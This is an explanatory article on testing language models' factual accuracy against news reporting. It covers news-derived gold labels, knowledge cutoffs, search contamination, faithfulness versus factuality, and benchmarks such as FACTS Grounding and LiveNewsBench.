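# Testing language models' factual accuracy against news reporting

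## What it means to check a model against the news

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them about current events. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key, to measure how often the chatbots' answers are right. The correct answer to each question is called its gold label.

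A benchmark builder can look up the gold label for a chemistry question in a reference work, but no reference work yet covers last week's events, and the builder did not witness them. Many builders therefore take their gold labels from news articles, or from later reports and fact-checks of the same events. A score on such a test measures how often the model agrees with the reporting. How well the score reflects factual accuracy depends on the quality of the reporting and on how the builder turned it into questions.

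### Why builders turn to news

News is plentiful, and every item is dated. For the November 2025 edition of *LiveFact*, a test of fake-news detection, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 737 events and 25,064 pieces of evidence about them. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept the 1,713 that passed a check by hand. Machine drafting also makes the work cheap. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) put the cost of a *LiveNewsBench* release of more than 1,000 questions at about $700.

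News reporters are also supposed to verify what they publish, and editors to correct errors, which is more than one can expect of a random web page. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses BBC News partly because its standards are consistent across its language services and the public trusts it. Zhang and her colleagues at Columbia University used a list of about 100 reputable outlets. Both studies relied on the outlets' reputations instead of checking each article.

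The main reason to use news, though, is that it is recent. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has seen no training text. If an event happened after that date, the model cannot have memorised the answer and has to find it some other way. With older question sets, the model may have memorised the answers. Without internet access, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74.3% of the questions in FreshQA, an older set whose answers its makers keep up to date, but only 20.5% of those in *LiveNewsBench*.

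### Cutoffs, web search and contamination

Apart from training, a model usually gets information about the news through web search, which lets it fetch pages while answering. The model sends a query to a search engine, receives a ranked list of links with short extracts, and opens the pages that look useful. A test on fresh news measures how well the system finds and reads the right page if web search is on, and what the model retained from training, plus guesswork, if it is off.

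Test builders compare the dates of news items with the models' cutoffs. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) collected only claims from October to December 2025 because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a cutoff of August 2025. The articles behind *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) all date from 17 or 18 November 2025, months after the cutoffs of the models under test. *FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 items from before the models' cutoffs and 1,802 from after them. It also tests each model on every question without a supporting passage, since the date alone does not establish whether a model can already answer it.

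That last precaution is sensible because cutoffs are imprecise. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the point at which the model's knowledge of a given resource stops. The two are often far apart, partly because recent web crawls contain many old copies of pages. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, Pęzik and colleagues measured a drop in knowledge at September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021.

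If a model's effective cutoff is later than its declared one, some of the "fresh" questions in a news test may concern events covered in its training data. An earlier effective cutoff does no harm. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and recommends using its release date as the strict upper limit. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on cutoffs for its search test because they differ between models. It instead uses obscure and multi-step questions, and keeps only those with answers that human raters did not expect to change within five years, which rules out most of what is in a newspaper.

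Models can infer some answers even when the questions are about events after their training cutoff. Without internet access, models still got between 3.5% and 21.5% of the human-checked *LiveNewsBench* questions right. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, and several models correctly guessed the CIA from the agency's history.

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data or search results. Newly written questions stay out of the training data for a while, but a model that searches the web can still find them or their answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of contamination through search, in which the model finds links to the benchmark, a question's text or source passage, or a question together with its answer. In the paper's tests on medical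 and science benchmarks, these leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

Their middle level doesn't suit news tests well. It includes retrieving the original article used to write a question, but in a news test with web search, the task is to find that article or another with the same facts. A published copy of the test's questions and answer key, by contrast, would spoil the test.

### Faithful and factual

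Checking a model against the news requires distinguishing faithfulness from factuality, two words people often use interchangeably. A statement is faithful if it agrees with a given source text, even if that text is wrong, and factual if it is true.

Research on automatic news summaries shows why faithfulness and factuality need separate words. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained readers to mark everything in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles that the article did not support. One article covered the race for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A machine summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both added "2016", which is true but unfaithful to the article. True additions were rare in the machine summaries, where over 90% of the material added from outside the article was wrong.

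Researchers have never settled on how to use "faithfulness" and "factuality". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers take the source text itself as "the fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. Cheng and colleagues use "factuality" for both agreement with a document and agreement with the world. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) contains a theorem that a faithful response is necessarily factual, assuming that the retrieved text is itself part of true knowledge about the world. That assumption is mild for an encyclopedia entry on a settled subject but strong for a news story filed two hours after an explosion.

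### From the answer to the event

Between a model's answer and the event stand the gold label and the article:

model's answer → gold label → article → event

The score measures the first link. In a multiple-choice test, a program compares the model's letter with the correct one. When models answer in their own words, builders mostly use another language model as a judge to grade the answers. The judge in *LLMLagBench* rates each answer for factual accuracy, relevance and faithfulness to the gold label, but only faithfulness counts towards the score. On 500 questions, its ratings were close to those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so graders can measure this link rather well.

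Researchers check labels against articles to some extent while building a benchmark, but not afterwards. One of the *LiveNewsBench* researchers compared questions and labels with their articles and rejected about 15% of those that had passed every automatic check. The usual procedure does not include checking whether the articles describe events correctly. The *LiveNewsBench* instructions require each question and answer to come solely from the articles, which keeps the labels close to their source but makes their accuracy depend on the newspaper's.

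In an invented example, a warehouse burns on a Monday evening, and at ten o'clock a newspaper reports 12 dead, citing a fire officer. This is a first report, meaning coverage published while an event is unfolding or within hours of it. That night a benchmark builder writes the question "How many people died in the warehouse fire?" and enters 12 as the gold label. On Wednesday the coroner lowers the death toll to 9 because rescuers had counted three victims twice. The newspaper's story about the coroner's announcement is a later report, a term that also covers corrections, official findings and fact-checks published after the first report about the same matter.

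| Model's answer | Agrees with Monday's article | True of the fire | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | yes | no | right |
| 9 | no | yes | wrong |
| 11 | no | no | wrong |

A model that answers 12 is marked correct because it matches the benchmark's article, even though the number is wrong. A model that answers 9 because it found Wednesday's story is right about the fire but is marked wrong. Suppose a third model answers 11 because a rival paper printed that number on Monday. Suzgun and colleagues call errors of this kind "source divergence", in which the model answers correctly from a source whose details differ from those of the benchmark's article. The term covers both 9 and 11, although only 11 is factually wrong.

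If every question has exactly one true answer and a share *e* of the gold labels is false, a model's real accuracy can differ from its score by at most *e* in either direction. It is lower by *e* if the model matched every false label, and higher by *e* if the model gave the true answer every time the label was false. With 3% false labels, a model that scores 90% has a real accuracy between 87% and 93%. That range is narrow enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but too wide to tell a model that scores 91% from one that scores 90%.

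Some builders avoid the difficulty by using dated labels, which are gold labels that hold only relative to the evidence available on a stated date. *LiveFact* can label the same claim "Ambiguous" on evidence from three days before the headline and "Real" once confirmation has appeared. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), fact-checkers judge each claim by what was available when the model produced it, and label it "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicts it. By that standard, "12 dead" would pass on Monday night. This seems fair to the model, but the test now measures sound judgement of the evidence available at the time rather than factuality.

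### Why a report changes

Whether a new figure makes an old gold label false depends on why the figure changed. The new report is an update if the situation has changed, a correction if the first report was wrong, and a redefinition if officials have changed what they are counting.

*NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classifies edits to published articles and, with the help of professional journalists, distinguishes updates from corrections. An "event" edit reflects a change in the world, such as a rising death count, while a "correction" fixes a factual error in the earlier version. In one example, an early article reported that the White House was on lockdown after a vehicle struck a barrier, and the next version reported that it was on lockdown for about an hour. The edit was not a correction, because the first version was true when it appeared. The scheme has no separate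 category for redefinition.

In the warehouse fire, a toll that rises from 9 to 12 because three of the injured die in hospital is an update. The label 9 was true on Monday and stays true if the question asks for the toll on Monday night. The coroner's finding is a correction. Twelve was never the number of people who had died, whatever date the question gives, though it may still be kept as a dated label. It would be a redefinition if 12 people really did die and the authorities later decided to list only deaths from burns and smoke, leaving out three heart attacks. Both numbers would then be true under their own definitions, and the question should have specified which definition to use. Later deaths can only raise a toll, so a drop from 12 to 9 must be a correction or a redefinition. A rise could be an update, a correction or a redefinition, and a builder who sees only the two numbers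 cannot tell which.

Many benchmark labels can go out of date simply because the facts change. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) selected the questions whose answers change over time from five popular general-knowledge benchmarks and compared the gold labels with current answers from the web. In July 2025, between 24% and 64% of those labels no longer matched. One benchmark still listed China as the most populous country, which is now India. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 8% and 24% of answers to the time-sensitive questions were up to date but marked wrong because the label was old. In a manual check, only about 90% of the web answers were correct, so some of the mismatches come from errors in the web answers.

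### The designs

The oldest design compares a model's text with one article, as Maynez and colleagues did with summaries. Question sets built from fresh news, such as *LiveNewsBench*, test for details that a model can hardly know without searching. In tests with dated evidence, such as *LiveFact*, the model judges a claim from the evidence available by a given day. Newsrooms and fact-checkers audit public chatbots by asking them questions about the news and marking the replies themselves. Studies of the reporting itself count how often articles are wrong, change after publication or contradict one another.

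## Comparing a model's text with one article

In the oldest design, the model reads an article and writes a summary or answers a question about it. A person or program then checks each statement in the output against the article. The checker doesn't have to research the event itself, which saves work.

### CNN/Daily Mail and XSum

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) introduced two collections of news articles that shaped this design, 93,000 from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both websites published each article with a few bullet points summarizing parts of it. The researchers removed one name at a time from a bullet point and had the model fill the gap using the article, which produced about a million questions without anyone having to write them. They also used a program to replace the names in the articles with placeholders, so that models had to rely on reading the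 article rather than on general knowledge.

*NewsQA* (2016) points out that filling the gap is mostly a matter of recognising entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Researchers apply this definition a little loosely, accepting a statement if a careful reader would conclude it from the text. Later teams dropped the gaps and used the bullet points as ready-made summaries.

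Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the second collection, XSum, from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. BBC articles often open with a sentence that summarizes the story, usually written by the same journalist. The researchers removed that sentence and used it as the gold summary of the remaining text. They wanted summaries that a program could not produce by copying. In XSum, 36% of the words in a summary do not appear in its article, compared with 17% for CNN and the Daily Mail.

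Removing an article's opening sentence can leave the facts in it unsupported by the remaining text, because journalists tend to give a full name, a job title or a date only once, at the top. Maynez and colleagues checked the opening sentences of 500 XSum articles, used as summaries, against the rest of the text, with three readers for each summary. In 76.9% of these sentences, all three readers marked at least one word as unsupported. Of all the sentences, 73.1% added something from outside the article, and 7.4% misrepresented or over-interpreted something in it. For instance, an article might mention Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two, while the summary had "President Obama".

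The four summarising programs in the same study included unsupported material in 73.1% to 79.3% of their summaries. The best program's rate was slightly lower than that of the journalists' gold summaries. However, the programs distorted the articles' content in 17% to 20% of their summaries, more than twice the journalists' rate.

These gold summaries were also a poor standard for marking. The usual score at the time, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the gold one, so a program could score higher by reproducing an unsupported fact from the gold summary. ROUGE's correlation with the readers' judgements of faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. A classifier that estimated whether the article entailed the program's summary, without using the gold one, reached 0.43. This correlation was only moderate, but it led researchers towards checking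 the output directly against the article.

XSum is an extreme case. According to the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Falke and colleagues found in 2019 that 25% of the summaries from three leading systems had unsupported content. *FEQA*, which covers both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, found that summaries that copied less from their articles had more unfaithful sentences.

Researchers still use both collections. The test suite in *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for national use, has 400 items from CNN/Daily Mail and 1,250 from the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. The model under test now checks the summaries. It reads an article and a summary and answers yes or no to whether the article directly supports the summary.

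### From statements to a score

Automatic checkers start by splitting the model's output into statements. Most split it into sentences, but some split it further into single claims, because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims.

The checker then decides whether the article entails each statement. Maynez and colleagues used a classifier trained on pairs of sentences. Today the checker is usually a large language model with written instructions. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues tested several sets of instructions in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). In one set, the checker must label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of support. The last label covers greetings and opinions. The checker must also copy out the passage that supports or contradicts the sentence, and may not use outside knowledge unless it is trivial.

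Finally, the checker combines the labels into a score. It can report the share of statements that the article supports, or it can fail the whole output if any statement is unsupported. Long outputs are more likely to fail under the second rule. If each statement independently has probability *p* of being supported, an output of *n* statements passes with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 0.98, an output of 10 statements passes 82% of the time, and one of 30 statements passes 55% of the time.

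Suppose Monday's article on the invented warehouse fire reads: "Twelve people died in a warehouse fire on Monday evening, a fire officer said. Crews put out the blaze within two hours." A model summarises it in four sentences.

| Sentence in the summary | Basis in the article | Label | True of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve people died in a warehouse fire on Monday. | "Twelve people died" | supported | no |
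| The fire burned for five hours. | "within two hours" | contradictory | no |
| The warehouse belonged to a furniture company. | none | unsupported | yes |
| It was a sad night for the town. | none | needs no support | (opinion) |

The article supports one of the three checkable sentences, so the summary scores 33% under the lenient rule and fails under the strict one. If the model had stopped after its first sentence, it would have scored 100% under both rules, even though the coroner later lowered the death toll in that sentence to 9. The sentence about the furniture company lowers the score although it is true. A very strict judge might also object to the first sentence, because the article attributes the number to a fire officer and the summary states it as fact. "A fire officer said that 12 people died" would have been both faithful to the article and true.

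A model can also do well on such a test without being useful. Any article entails its own first sentence, as Maynez and colleagues note, so a model that copies that sentence gets a perfect score. They suggest combining entailment with a comparison to a reference summary, which would penalise a copied sentence that leaves out the main point.

They also tried a method in which one program writes questions from the summary and another looks for the answers in the article. It hardly worked. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with the readers' judgements. One summary contained the garbled statement that a coal mine "has collapsed as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The first program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, the second found "coal" in the article, and the statement passed.

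### Hallucinations that are true

Researchers call unsupported material in a model's output a hallucination, a word that suggests the model made it up. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, examined how much of it is false. They labelled the 2,838 people, places, dates and numbers in 800 XSum summaries written by BART, a summarising model of the time, and looked up online any that the source article did not support.

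| Detail in the summary | Share of 2,838 |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Absent from the article, true | 15.5% |
| Absent from the article, false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
| Distorts something in the article | 1.9% |

Slightly more than half of the details the model added from outside the article were true. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly expanded this to European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Another summary placed the shooting in a Sydney siege at the "Waverley cafe", when it took place at the Lindt Cafe. A third, about Keira Knightley's wedding, correctly added that the groom was British and that the wedding was in France. It also called Knightley an Oscar winner, although she had only been nominated, and the paper's discussion of the example omits this error.

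These results seem to conflict with those of Maynez and colleagues, who found over 90% of such additions to be wrong. Part of the difference probably comes from the models, since BART was newer and had learned from more text. Cao and colleagues also judged each detail separately, whereas Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false name made a summary false even if everything else it added was correct.

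A model with a "hallucination rate" of 10% on a test against one article may have written nothing false in that 10% of its summaries.

### FACTS Grounding

The best-known current test of this kind is Google's FACTS Grounding. It has 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), a user request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. A judge fails a response if it contains any claim that the document does not support. Other judges look for evasive answers, such as saying that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell. The response also fails if these judges all agree that it does not address the request.

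Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) classifies its documents as medical (29.0%), legal (22.3%), internet and technology (19.2%), financial (18.1%) and retail (11.4%). It has no news category, and articles from news sites could be in any of these groups, so the share of news is unknown. The test therefore measures how well models keep to a document in general, and applying its results to news requires assuming that models treat a newspaper story in much the same way.

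When the test came out in December 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. Cheng and colleagues published a second version a year later. It kept the documents and requests but changed the judges and their instructions, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. In the new version, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 (69.6%), the newer Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (62.1%). OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, although it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by eleven points on the suite's web search test. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows such rankings.

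These scores depend heavily on the judges. In the first version, the Gemini judge passed 91% of the public responses from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the GPT-4o judge passed 82% of them. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own model's responses about three points higher on average, so they averaged the verdicts of three judges from different companies. The second version uses two judges, from Google and OpenAI, which both have models in the ranking.

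Cheng and colleagues tested the new judges on 320 responses that people had already labelled, about 79% of them as grounded in the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the people on 76% of the responses and GPT-5 on 72%, while a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 79%. Because such a judge would be useless, they chose judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. The precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the responses that people had rejected. GPT-5 passed about a third of those and failed more than a quarter of the responses that people had accepted. With judges this inaccurate, the gap between 74% and 36% is surely meaningful, but the gap between 69.6% and 69.0% is not.

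### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

The software company Vectara has run a public ranking of models by hallucination rate since 2023. The first version used 1,000 short documents, primarily news text from CNN/Daily Mail, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard* page. By August 2025, this version could no longer separate the best models. A copy of the results on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes software projects, shows the top four with rates between 0.6% and 0.8%.

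In late 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, which it does not publish. They cover ten subjects, including politics, sports, medicine and law. Vectara shows two samples, an NBC News piece about panic attacks and a passage from an electronic device's technical manual. It does not state what share of the documents is news.

The model must summarise each document using only the information in it, without inferring anything. Vectara's own detection model then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara leaves a document out of a model's hallucination rate if the model declines to summarise it, so it also publishes how often each model answers.

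The new documents raised the rates sharply, and the lowest rate, 3.3%, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, rather than from one of the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models were in the same range in May 2026, with 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to a snapshot that the software company CodingFleet reproduced.

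Small models may do better on this test because they know less and so have less to add, not because they are more truthful. The detector checks whether the document supports an addition, not whether the addition is true. Nobody has sorted these hallucinations into true and false ones, as Cao and colleagues did with theirs, so this explanation is a guess. The detector also makes mistakes. Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) cites the limits of existing detectors as the reason for building a new judge, which relies on examples of hallucinations that people have marked.

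### Lost hedges

A summary can keep every name and number in its source and still mislead if it changes "may cause" to "causes". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite 397 sentences, each reporting a scientific finding, as if for *The New York Times*. The rewrite differed from the original in certainty in 44.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 nano, the lowest rate of the five, and in 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. News texts that people had written about the findings differed in certainty in 23.9% of cases.

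To measure this, one would ideally give each text a certainty *c* between 0 and 1 and compute

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

with the distortion rate being the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. Belem and colleagues found that existing programs for scoring single texts gave nearly everything a high score and missed small shifts. They therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly. It saw them as Text A and Text B, without knowing which was the original, listed the signs of certainty in each, and then chose on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It did this twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it favoured the same text both times, the milder of its two verdicts stood, and if it switched sides, the pair counted as a tie. Every other result counted as distortion, including a slight difference.

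To validate the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, while a single person's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts the typical reader's verdict better than a randomly chosen reader would, but readers often disagree about whether the certainty has changed at all, so the percentages are imprecise too.

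The human figure also needs care because, although it comes from the same judge, the journalists were not following the models' instructions and may have had more context and other aims. Belem and colleagues do not treat it as a controlled comparison. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the models do more than copy journalists' habits.

Averaged over the five models, 64.3% of the news rewrites changed the certainty of the finding, and 39.7% raised it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often switched to the language of science reporting, with phrases like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "We find". Among larger models, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of the findings and GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%. Instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty lowered the five-model average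 from 64.3% to 41.9%. With those instructions, the models overstated findings about as often as they understated them.

An entailment check should in principle catch overstatement, because "X causes Y" does not follow from "X may cause Y". It would miss most understatement, because the weaker claim does follow from the stronger one. A text could therefore get a perfect entailment score and still not convey the article's level of certainty.

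### When the article is wrong

Journalists overstate findings as well. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that around 30% of scientific findings are exaggerated by the time they appear in the media. A model that faithfully summarises an exaggerated article repeats the overstatement and still gets a perfect score.

A better checker would not help, because the score depends only on the article and the model's text. Entailment shows only that a statement is true if the article is true.

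Even researchers who set out to measure truth separately from agreement with the article have trusted the article. Maynez and colleagues let their readers consult Wikipedia and Google, but counted any summary that contradicted the article as false and any faithful summary as factual without looking it up. They also did not check the journalists' sentences, which they called "presumably factual". Cao and colleagues likewise looked up only the details that were missing from the article. If the BBC had got a name wrong and a model had repeated it, neither team would have caught the error.

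FACTS Grounding goes further and forbids the model to use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. This is the right rule for a lawyer who needs to know what a contract says, but it is less suitable for someone who wants to know how many people died in a fire.

To estimate factuality from faithfulness, one also needs to know how often the articles are right. Suppose an article supports 95% of a model's statements, and 97% of those are true. Then about 92% of all the statements are both supported and true. The unsupported 5% could be true or false, so the model's factual accuracy is between 92% and 97%. The test measures only the 95% figure, so the 97% has to come from other evidence about the same events, such as later reports or the web pages some graders use to check free-form answers claim by claim.

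## Building question sets from fresh news

To build a question set from fresh news, the builder uses an article to write a question and to mark the model's answer. The model receives only the question, not the article, and has to find the answer on the web or do without it.

### Weekly quizzes and changing answers

Some news websites already write questions of this kind for their readers. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) collected about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from quizzes by CNN, USA Today and The Week, and posted them every Saturday. Anyone could enter a system until the next set appeared. The project tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on 1,470 questions between June 2022 and June 2023. The model chose the right option 44.9% of the time without search results, and 66.5% when given extracts from the top five results of a Google search.

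The search covered only the three outlets that had written the quizzes, so GPT-3 seldom encountered conflicting accounts. The researchers reviewed its free-form answers from the first six weeks and found 52% correct, 34% wrong because the search had missed the right article, and 13% wrong because GPT-3 had misread what it found. If the search returned only old articles, GPT-3 gave an outdated answer without any warning. For example, a July 2022 quiz asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The expected answer was Boris Johnson, but GPT-3 answered Andrew Cuomo, who had resigned as governor of New York the year before. The question was also incorrect, because a British prime minister is not a head of state.

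Quizzes written for readers are too easy for a search test. The researchers scored 96.7% on 300 of the questions using Google. The supply of questions also depends on what three websites publish. The dataset ends in January 2024, so *NeoQA* (2025) had to gather 660 later questions from archived copies of the quizzes.

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) kept the questions fixed and updated the answers instead. Its question set, FreshQA, has 600 questions split equally among four types. Some answers never change, some change over several years, and some change within a year, such as the title of Brad Pitt's most recent film. The remaining questions have a false premise, such as one asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where the authorities did not let him play. In April 2023, models without search scored between 0.8% and 46.4% when graded only on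 their main answers. The best score was 32.0% under stricter grading, which counted the whole answer as wrong if any detail was false.

People have to update FreshQA's answers by hand, so Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. The fixed questions have also become easier for newer models to answer from memory. Vu and colleagues noted that a model trained in 2021 could correctly name *Succession* as the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama because the show had also won in 2020. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 for *LiveNewsBench*, it could answer 47.4% of even the fast-changing FreshQA questions without internet access.

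### From an event to a question

Zhang and colleagues plan to replace both the questions and the answers in *LiveNewsBench*, from February 2026, every quarter. Their program starts from Wikipedia's current-events pages, which summarise each day's major news. GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query, and the Brave search engine looks for articles dated from 3 days before the event to 11 days after it.

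This search covers only the roughly 100 approved outlets. They include Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC, but also Breitbart, the Daily Mail, and the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, to cover a range of regions and political leanings. The program then adds the news articles that Wikipedia cites for the event, which may come from other outlets. It downloads archived copies so that the text stays the same, and GPT-4.1 removes articles about other events. On average, 5.3 articles per event remain.

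GPT-5.1 reads these articles, drafts several questions and picks the best. The question must make sense to someone who has not seen the articles, have a short factual answer, and require facts from more than one article. One example in the instructions is how many payloads the two lunar landers on a SpaceX launch in January 2025 carried in total (16). GPT-5.1 has to quote the sentences it relied on. It may also skip an event, and is instructed to do so rather than write a poor question.

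Next, GPT-5.1 receives only the question and the articles and works out the answer again. The program keeps the question if the two answers agree. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both steps because other models read less well and would have answered the hard questions incorrectly, causing the program to discard those questions. GPT-5.1 then checks each question and answer against a reworded version of the rules.

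For the last check, one of the researchers went through the surviving pairs, accepting or rejecting each without editing it, until 200 had passed. The researcher rejected about 15%. An outside researcher judged 100 pairs, rejected 19% and agreed with the first researcher on 92%.

Most pairs were acceptable to begin with, so much of the 92% agreement could have arisen by chance. Two people rejecting 15% and 19% of the pairs at random would agree on about 72%. If the first reader rejected 15 of those 100 pairs, then both readers rejected 13 and the outsider alone rejected another 6. About 7% of the pairs that the first reader accepted (6 of 85) would then have failed a second reading. Readers rejected pairs for breaking the rules, such as by asking questions that were too easy, as well as for wrong answers, so the rejection rates don't measure the share of false labels.

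### Scores with and without search

The first release has 340 test questions about events in November and December 2025, including the 200 that passed the human check. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models on those 200, allowing each up to five searches and five page visits per question.

| Model | Without search | With search | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 74.5 |
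| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% | 46.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | 17.0 |

With search, accuracy ranged from 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to 90.0% for GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's own search tool. Without search, the nine models tested both ways scored 17 to 74.5 percentage points lower.

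A model can score low on this test for reasons other than being bad at finding news. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 40.0% when it used Anthropic's search tool instead of the researchers' own. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.0% with three searches allowed, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven, which looks like variation between runs rather than an effect of the search limit. With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the test can't reliably rank the top few models.

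Newer models score about as well with search as the best of these, and some score much higher without it. In August, Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems, published *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), which covers four models and 1,329 *LiveNewsBench* questions. With the You.com search engine, all four models scored between 79.2% and 84.8%. Without search, GLM-5.2 scored 2.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 50.7%. The events were 8 to 16 months old by August. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 64% of the questions about May 2025 from memory, but 34% of those about December. After about a year, then, at least some models can answer many of the questions from memory, so anyone who reuses a question set has to measure the score without search again.

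*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests freshness more strictly. People wrote its 335 questions around obscure facts from the previous 90 days, and every model scored below 2% without search. The researchers also found that memory affects how models search. On questions from BrowseComp, an older test built on hard-to-find facts, six models without search answered an average of 26.1% correctly in at least one of four attempts. The average dropped to 6.2% when the models could search only a collection that had been stripped of every document supporting the answer. The models often searched for confirmation of their own guesses and abandoned correct ones when they found none. Subtracting the score without search from the score with it therefore gives only a rough idea of what a model can discover on the web.

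### Errors that the articles share

Every check in *LiveNewsBench* compares the answer with the articles behind the question, so an error that all the articles share can pass. Suppose five articles about a warehouse fire name the building's previous owner as its current one because they all copied the name from the same news agency. GPT-5.1 writes a question about the owner and enters the wrong name as the gold label. It gets the same name when it works out the answer again, and the human reader, who also finds that name, accepts the question.

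Articles about the same event are often not independent sources. Braintrust points out that twenty outlets can republish the same agency story. When it raised the number of search results from 5 to 20 of each kind, the extra results contained fewer new websites and more repeated text.

Requiring a question to draw on several articles does not make its label more reliable either. The instructions require the question to combine different facts rather than cross-check one, and each fact can come from a single article. If each fact is true with probability *r*, independently of the others, and the answer depends on *k* of them, all of them are true with probability *rᵏ*. For three facts with *r* = 0.98, that is about 94%. Combining more facts therefore makes a question harder for the model but also more exposed to errors in the reporting.

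Archived copies add a smaller risk. If a newspaper corrects a story after the archive has saved it, GPT-5.1 reads the uncorrected version.

Zhang and colleagues take the top score of 90% as a sign that few of the questions and answers are wrong. The score does show that a system working from the open web can match nine labels in ten, so not many of the questions can be garbled or unanswerable. But the score is weaker evidence that the labels are true, because a system that reads the same mistaken reports that a false label was based on will also match that label.

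Braintrust found one label that is probably false. The question asks how many seats the party Forum for Democracy gained in the 2025 Dutch election compared with 2023. Every system it ran reported a rise from three seats to seven, a gain of four, but the gold label is three. That label would fit an article that gave the party six seats, as an election-night projection might, but Braintrust does not trace its source. The mistake came to light because later reports had a different number. If every report had repeated the wrong number, the systems would probably have agreed with the label.

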